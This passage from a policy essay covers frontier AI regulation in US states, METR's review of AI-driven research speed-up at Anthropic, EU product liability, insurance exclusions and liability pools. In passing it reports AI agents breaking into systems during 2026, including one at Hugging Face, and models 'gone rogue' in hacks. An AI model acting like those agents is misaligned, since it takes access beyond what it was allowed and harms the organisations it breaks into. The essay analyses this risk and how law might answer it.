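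The Accord has some advantages over the state laws. It starts a year before the Illinois audits, and its commitments do not depend on a company having $500 million in revenue. A voluntary promise is also quicker to change than a law when a technical standard turns out to be wrong. Basu (2026) is more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

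Another federal scheme is harder to judge because its rules are secret. Newsday reported that Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government, if the developer agrees, examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish the framework for these checks. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to release it. Some test questions have to stay secret, but the government could publish who decides, what kinds of risk it looks for and what happens when it finds one.

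### Federal efforts to override the states

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to National Law Review, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

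As of early December 2026, the order had not stopped California's or New York's law. California's was in force, and New York had opened registration for developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have created essentially a national framework without federal action. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers are unlikely to write one safety plan for these states and another for the rest of the country.

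The usual argument for a federal override, that companies should not have to follow 50 different laws, applies less to frontier models because the three state laws mostly agree. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of laws, but a company that can report an incident within 72 hours can also meet a 15-day deadline. New York's new oversight office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

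Open Magazine's account of the signing, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. If Congress made the Accord law and overrode the state laws in the same bill, the new rules could be stronger or weaker than the states' current ones, depending mainly on whether the audits came with penalties and whether anyone outside the company could read them.

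### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside check has already shown that an assessor can learn a lot inside an AI company, though little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company builds new models faster, outsiders have less time to examine each one.

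Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

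METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was that scores on an index combining many standard tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the overall acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is another reason to doubt a law that relies on counting operations.

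The assessment also checked Anthropic's statements about itself. In August, the company's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

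The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

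METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse.

Readers cannot check most of the November assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of progress in training methods and details of what might slow future progress. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster AI development could increase the risk METR was studying. But the information is also commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot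 tell which motive decided a particular redaction.

METR could at least disclose that redactions had happened and where its findings depended on them. Its terms were worse for an earlier review, published in October: Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

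METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised their redactions. An auditor that a company hires under the Accord or the Illinois law will similarly worry about losing its next contract. A legal right to see the records would help, and so would a rule that only a regulator can dismiss the auditor early. METR's work also differs from what Illinois requires. METR examined whether Anthropic's assessment of the risk was right, whereas an Illinois auditor could confirm that Anthropic had assessed the risk as it promised in its framework.

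### Disclosure or binding limits

Supporters of disclosure and voluntary commitments can argue that governments do not yet know enough to set good limits, and the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold is evidence for this. It looked sensible when California's legislators chose it in 2025, but by the end of 2026 it did not cover most of the new models from one leading developer. If the same threshold had been used for licensing, companies would have had a strong reason to stay just below it. Licensing could also protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long delays, and it would give officials power over a technology that they want to use themselves.

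Disclosure has already done some good. People outside Anthropic could question whether its models had crossed the threshold only because the company published its report and gave METR access. Employees, journalists and state lawyers can also compare a published plan with what the company does.

Disclosure helps only if someone can act on it. When Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold, its own policy determined what had to happen next, and it can rewrite that policy. A developer that fears losing customers to a rival may accept a risk that it would refuse if every competitor had to refuse it too. Publishing the plan does not remove that pressure, and a $3 million fine is too small to offset it.

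Full licensing would require an agreed test of when a model is too dangerous to release, and no such test exists for most risks. A state could still adopt binding rules that don't depend on one. It could require an outside assessment before release as well as once a year, guarantee the assessor's access, and require that the unredacted report go to a public authority, which must keep it confidential. Mowshowitz supports a one-time disclosure of this kind, in which Congress would subpoena the full METR report. The authority could also have the power to delay a release for a limited time if the assessor found that the company had broken its own framework, which an auditor can determine.

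Timing is also a reason for stronger rules now. The Illinois audits begin 14 months after METR finished its work at Anthropic. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it will make as much progress in those 14 months as it would have made in about 28 months at the earlier rate.

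## Who pays for the damage: product liability, insurance and what they leave out

Fines under the EU's AI Act and the American state laws go to public authorities, not to the people an AI model harms. Those people usually have to sue for compensation, and customers' contracts may cap what they can recover. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law will make it easier to claim for some harms, mainly injuries and damaged property.

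### Software and AI as products

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's own device or over the internet, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

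The directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which moved the date one day earlier. Older products stay under the old rules. But if an update or continuous learning substantially changes an AI system, the system counts as a new product from then on. AI companies replace their models so often that most of their products will probably come under the new rules soon.

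An injured person must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

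An injured person can claim compensation even if they aren't a customer, and neither a contract nor a national law can cap what the manufacturer owes them. If the defect is in a component from another company, such as an AI model, they can claim the full amount from either company. The developer of a model used in hundreds of products therefore can't leave every claim to the small companies that built those products.

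### How a victim can prove a defect

Suppose an AI app tells a diabetic patient to take the wrong dose of insulin, and she ends up in hospital. The app's history and her medical records make her claim plausible, so a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if the app obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the case is so technical that she still has excessive difficulty proving it, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

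Two of the manufacturer's defences are especially relevant to AI. A company is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which would help a developer whose unreleased model causes harm during a test. It is also not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. AI developers may use this defence often, because nobody fully understands how large models work. But the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew, and it takes into account knowledge available throughout the time the company controls the product. A developer that keeps updating its model therefore can't rely only on what researchers knew when it released the first version.

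### Which losses the directive covers

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. A successful claim also covers resulting financial losses, such as wages lost during a hospital stay.

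The table applies these rules to losses like those in earlier cases, assuming that the product is new enough to come under the directive.

| Loss | Can the person or company claim? |
|---|---|
| Injury to a patient because defective software fails in a hospital | Yes |
| Family photographs that an update deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Medically recognised psychological harm from a sexual deepfake | Possibly, if the image generator was defective |
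| The invasion of privacy from the same deepfake | No |
| Sales that a shop loses during a cloud outage | No |
| Discrimination by a hiring model | No |
| Damage to public debate or trust in elections | No |

The deepfake claim is uncertain partly because the directive does not treat information as a product. A developer could argue that the picture is only information. The victim could reply that her claim concerns the software that made the picture. Her reading seems better, but the courts will have to decide.

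Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike crash covers only companies' losses, so none of it would qualify under the directive. The same limit affects people who use AI agents to handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses.

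There are good reasons for some of these limits. If every business that lost sales in an outage could sue the cloud provider, one fault might produce thousands of claims of unpredictable size. Businesses can also buy insurance or negotiate with their suppliers, though few have much bargaining power. These reasons do not apply to a job applicant who has no contract with the company that made the screening software. The applicant can still sue under discrimination law, as Derek Mobley is doing against Workday, but cannot rely on the directive's rules on evidence.

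### Few countries were ready

All 27 EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), bringing the total to at least four.

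The delay matters because a person generally can't use an EU directive against a private company until it is in national law. A patient in Spain could therefore have weaker rights than one in Hungary after an identical injury. Some differences will remain even after every country has put the directive into law. Germany, for example, lets companies escape liability for most products by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, but Finland does not allow this defence.

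### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the claims that product liability leaves out. It would have helped people sue under national law for harm caused by someone's fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed that the fault had caused the damage unless the defendant proved otherwise.

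The proposal failed soon after work on it seemed to have resumed. On 21 January 2025, Axel Voss, the German conservative leading the European Parliament's work on it, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. A public consultation opened on 3 February. Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

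Voss blamed lobbying by large technology companies. He also rejected the argument that the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary, because the Act tries to prevent harm, while the directive would have applied after harm occurred. But the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) quotes lawyers who thought EU digital law was already too complicated. One of them, Peter Craddock, said that victims of discrimination by AI could still sue under national law, usually without massive differences in outcome.

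Craddock is right that these victims can still sue, but they need evidence to win, and the company usually holds it. The proposal had weaknesses, though. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone criticises its vague conditions, such as "excessive difficulty", and an apparent exemption for cases where a person makes the final decision after advice from an AI system. An employer that followed a screening model's scores without much thought might have used that exemption. Companies would still have needed lawyers in each country, because the proposal left national rules on fault unchanged. Frattone concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

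The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revived the dispute. In a parliamentary debate that October, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should be liable for harm, just as the maker of an exploding phone charger is. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

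The Product Liability Directive already treats AI that injures someone like a faulty charger, which weakens the comparison between the two. The directive still leaves out financial loss, discrimination and harm during testing. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development, so companies could no longer argue in their defence that they had not yet released the model.

### Calls for strict liability in the United States

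Liability has also gained support in the United States among people who disagree about much else in AI policy. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Trump administration supports using legal liability to enforce AI safety, though Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who should pay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

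American courts could apply an existing doctrine to advanced AI without waiting for Congress. Under this doctrine, people who carry out ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every precaution. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure.

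Strict liability does not depend on fault, so victims do not have to show which precaution a developer should have taken. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

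Any liability rule has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful, because it treats any loss larger than its assets as if it were equal to them.

Suppose an AI company is worth €10 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing €100 billion in harm. The expected harm is €1 billion. But the company would lose at most €10 billion, so its expected payment is at most €100 million. Other people bear at least €900 million of the expected harm.

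Now suppose a safeguard would cost €80 million and halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm by €500 million, so society would be much better off with it. Under strict liability, however, it would reduce the company's expected payment by only €50 million, from €100 million to €50 million, so a company that cared only about its own costs would not buy it.

A rule based on fault can work better here. If the company is liable only when it fails to use the safeguard, spending €80 million on the safeguard lets it avoid the whole expected payment of €100 million. Shavell found that, for this reason, limited assets weaken incentives less under a fault rule. But the court has to know that the safeguard exists and was worth using, which is hard with a new technology. Victims also receive nothing if the company was careful. If the safeguard cost €300 million, the company would not buy it under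 either rule.

The largest technology companies could pay for many disasters that would bankrupt a start-up. Strict liability would therefore influence Google more than a small developer with an equally dangerous model. But a large company could weaken this effect by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company pay too.

### What insurers have done

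Insurance could help by making an insurer's assets available to pay claims against the company, but many insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

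*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. No insurer offered replacement cover through the regular state-regulated market. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies, which cover claims such as injury and property damage, and professional liability policies, which cover bad advice and mistakes. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most clients had not checked their cover.

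Most policies still do not mention AI, but that does not mean they cover it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report warning that the omission could lead to disputed claims. Explicit exclusions can also cause problems if they are too broad. A clause that excludes anything involving AI might remove cover for an ordinary accident because an employee had used a chatbot to plan the work. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more precise approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

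Correlated failure helps explain why insurers are cautious. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing €1 million. If the losses are independent, about 100 businesses claim each year, and total claims will almost always be between €60 million and €140 million. If all 10,000 use one AI model and fail together, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing €10 billion and otherwise owes nothing. The average is €100 million a year in both cases, but an insurer that collected that much in premiums would need a century to save €10 billion.

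The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, many of them much smaller than the developers. If a business has few assets and no insurance for AI, its customers may be unable to recover their losses from it. They could still sue the developer under the Product Liability Directive, but only for the kinds of harm the directive covers.

### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require developers to buy insurance before releasing a dangerous model, much as drivers must insure their cars. In the example above, if the 1 percent risk is annual, an insurer covering the full €100 billion would need at least €1 billion a year in premiums. Halving the risk could reduce the premium by €500 million, so the company would now buy the safeguard even at a cost of €300 million.

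Insurance gives a company a reason to reduce its risk only if the insurer can tell how safe the company is. Otherwise the insurer must charge careful and careless companies the same premium, and neither can lower its premium by reducing its risk. An insurer can require tests and inspections as a condition of cover, but it has little past data on AI disasters to use in setting a price.

The larger difficulty is finding an insurer able to pay. A law that required €100 billion of cover could amount to a ban if nobody sold such a policy. If the law instead required €20 billion of cover on top of the company's own €10 billion, victims could recover 30 percent of their losses rather than 10 percent. A government could start with the amount insurers are willing to offer and raise it as they learn to measure the risk. It could also require more cover for more dangerous models.

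### An industry pool like the one for nuclear power

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires the operator of each large plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of roughly $25 million a year.

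With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The second layer has never been used. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear power plant, the insurers paid about $71 million from the first layer.

A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. Ten companies would each have to pledge €10 billion to cover the €100 billion disaster. Google could pledge that much, but the company in the example would have to pledge everything it owns. That company would still pay only €10 billion for an accident it caused. Its expected payment would remain €100 million, so the pool alone would not make it more careful.

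But the other nine companies would each face an expected payment of €100 million for the same accident, so they would have a strong reason to inspect their riskiest member, and to charge it more or expel it if it did not improve. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the leading AI companies, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research.

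AI companies compete with each other more directly than American nuclear plants usually do, so a developer might refuse to let a rival inspect its training methods. The pool would therefore probably need independent inspectors. Large members could also set standards that keep out new competitors. To prevent this, a public authority could approve the standards and hear appeals from companies that the pool rejects. A flaw shared by several models could also cause many losses at once.

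A pool would at least give victims somewhere to claim if a developer went bankrupt. The Product Liability Directive allows EU governments to set up compensation schemes for this situation, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Compulsory insurance and pools still depend on someone being able to pay after a disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes charging companies earlier. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, so the company would pay for it while it still had the money.

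Suppose the faults that give the company's model a 1 percent chance of causing the €100 billion disaster also give it a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller incident with €20 million in damage. Ordinary liability for the disaster leaves €900 million of expected harm unpaid. To charge the company for that amount, a court would divide it by the 10 percent chance of the smaller incident and award €9 billion in punitive damages if that incident happened. The company's total expected payment for the disaster risk would then be €1 billion, equal to the expected harm. The company could just afford to pay what it owed after the smaller incident, though it could not pay for the disaster.

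The example also shows why courts would struggle to apply the idea. The award is 450 times the actual damage, but the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts can give some weight to harm that could have happened, but they normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Most European countries don't use punitive damages for such cases, and the Product Liability Directive provides only for compensation.

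The court would also have to estimate how likely the disaster was. If the true chance was 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the right award would be €900 million, not €9 billion. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. Some disasters might also happen without a smaller incident first.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind, because the known damage was limited but similar agents could have reached a hospital or a bank. A large award might have persuaded OpenAI and its rivals to secure their tests better. But it would also have given Anthropic a strong reason not to search its own records for similar incidents. Punitive damages for near misses would therefore need to come with a legal duty to look for incidents and report them, and a much heavier penalty for a company that hides one.
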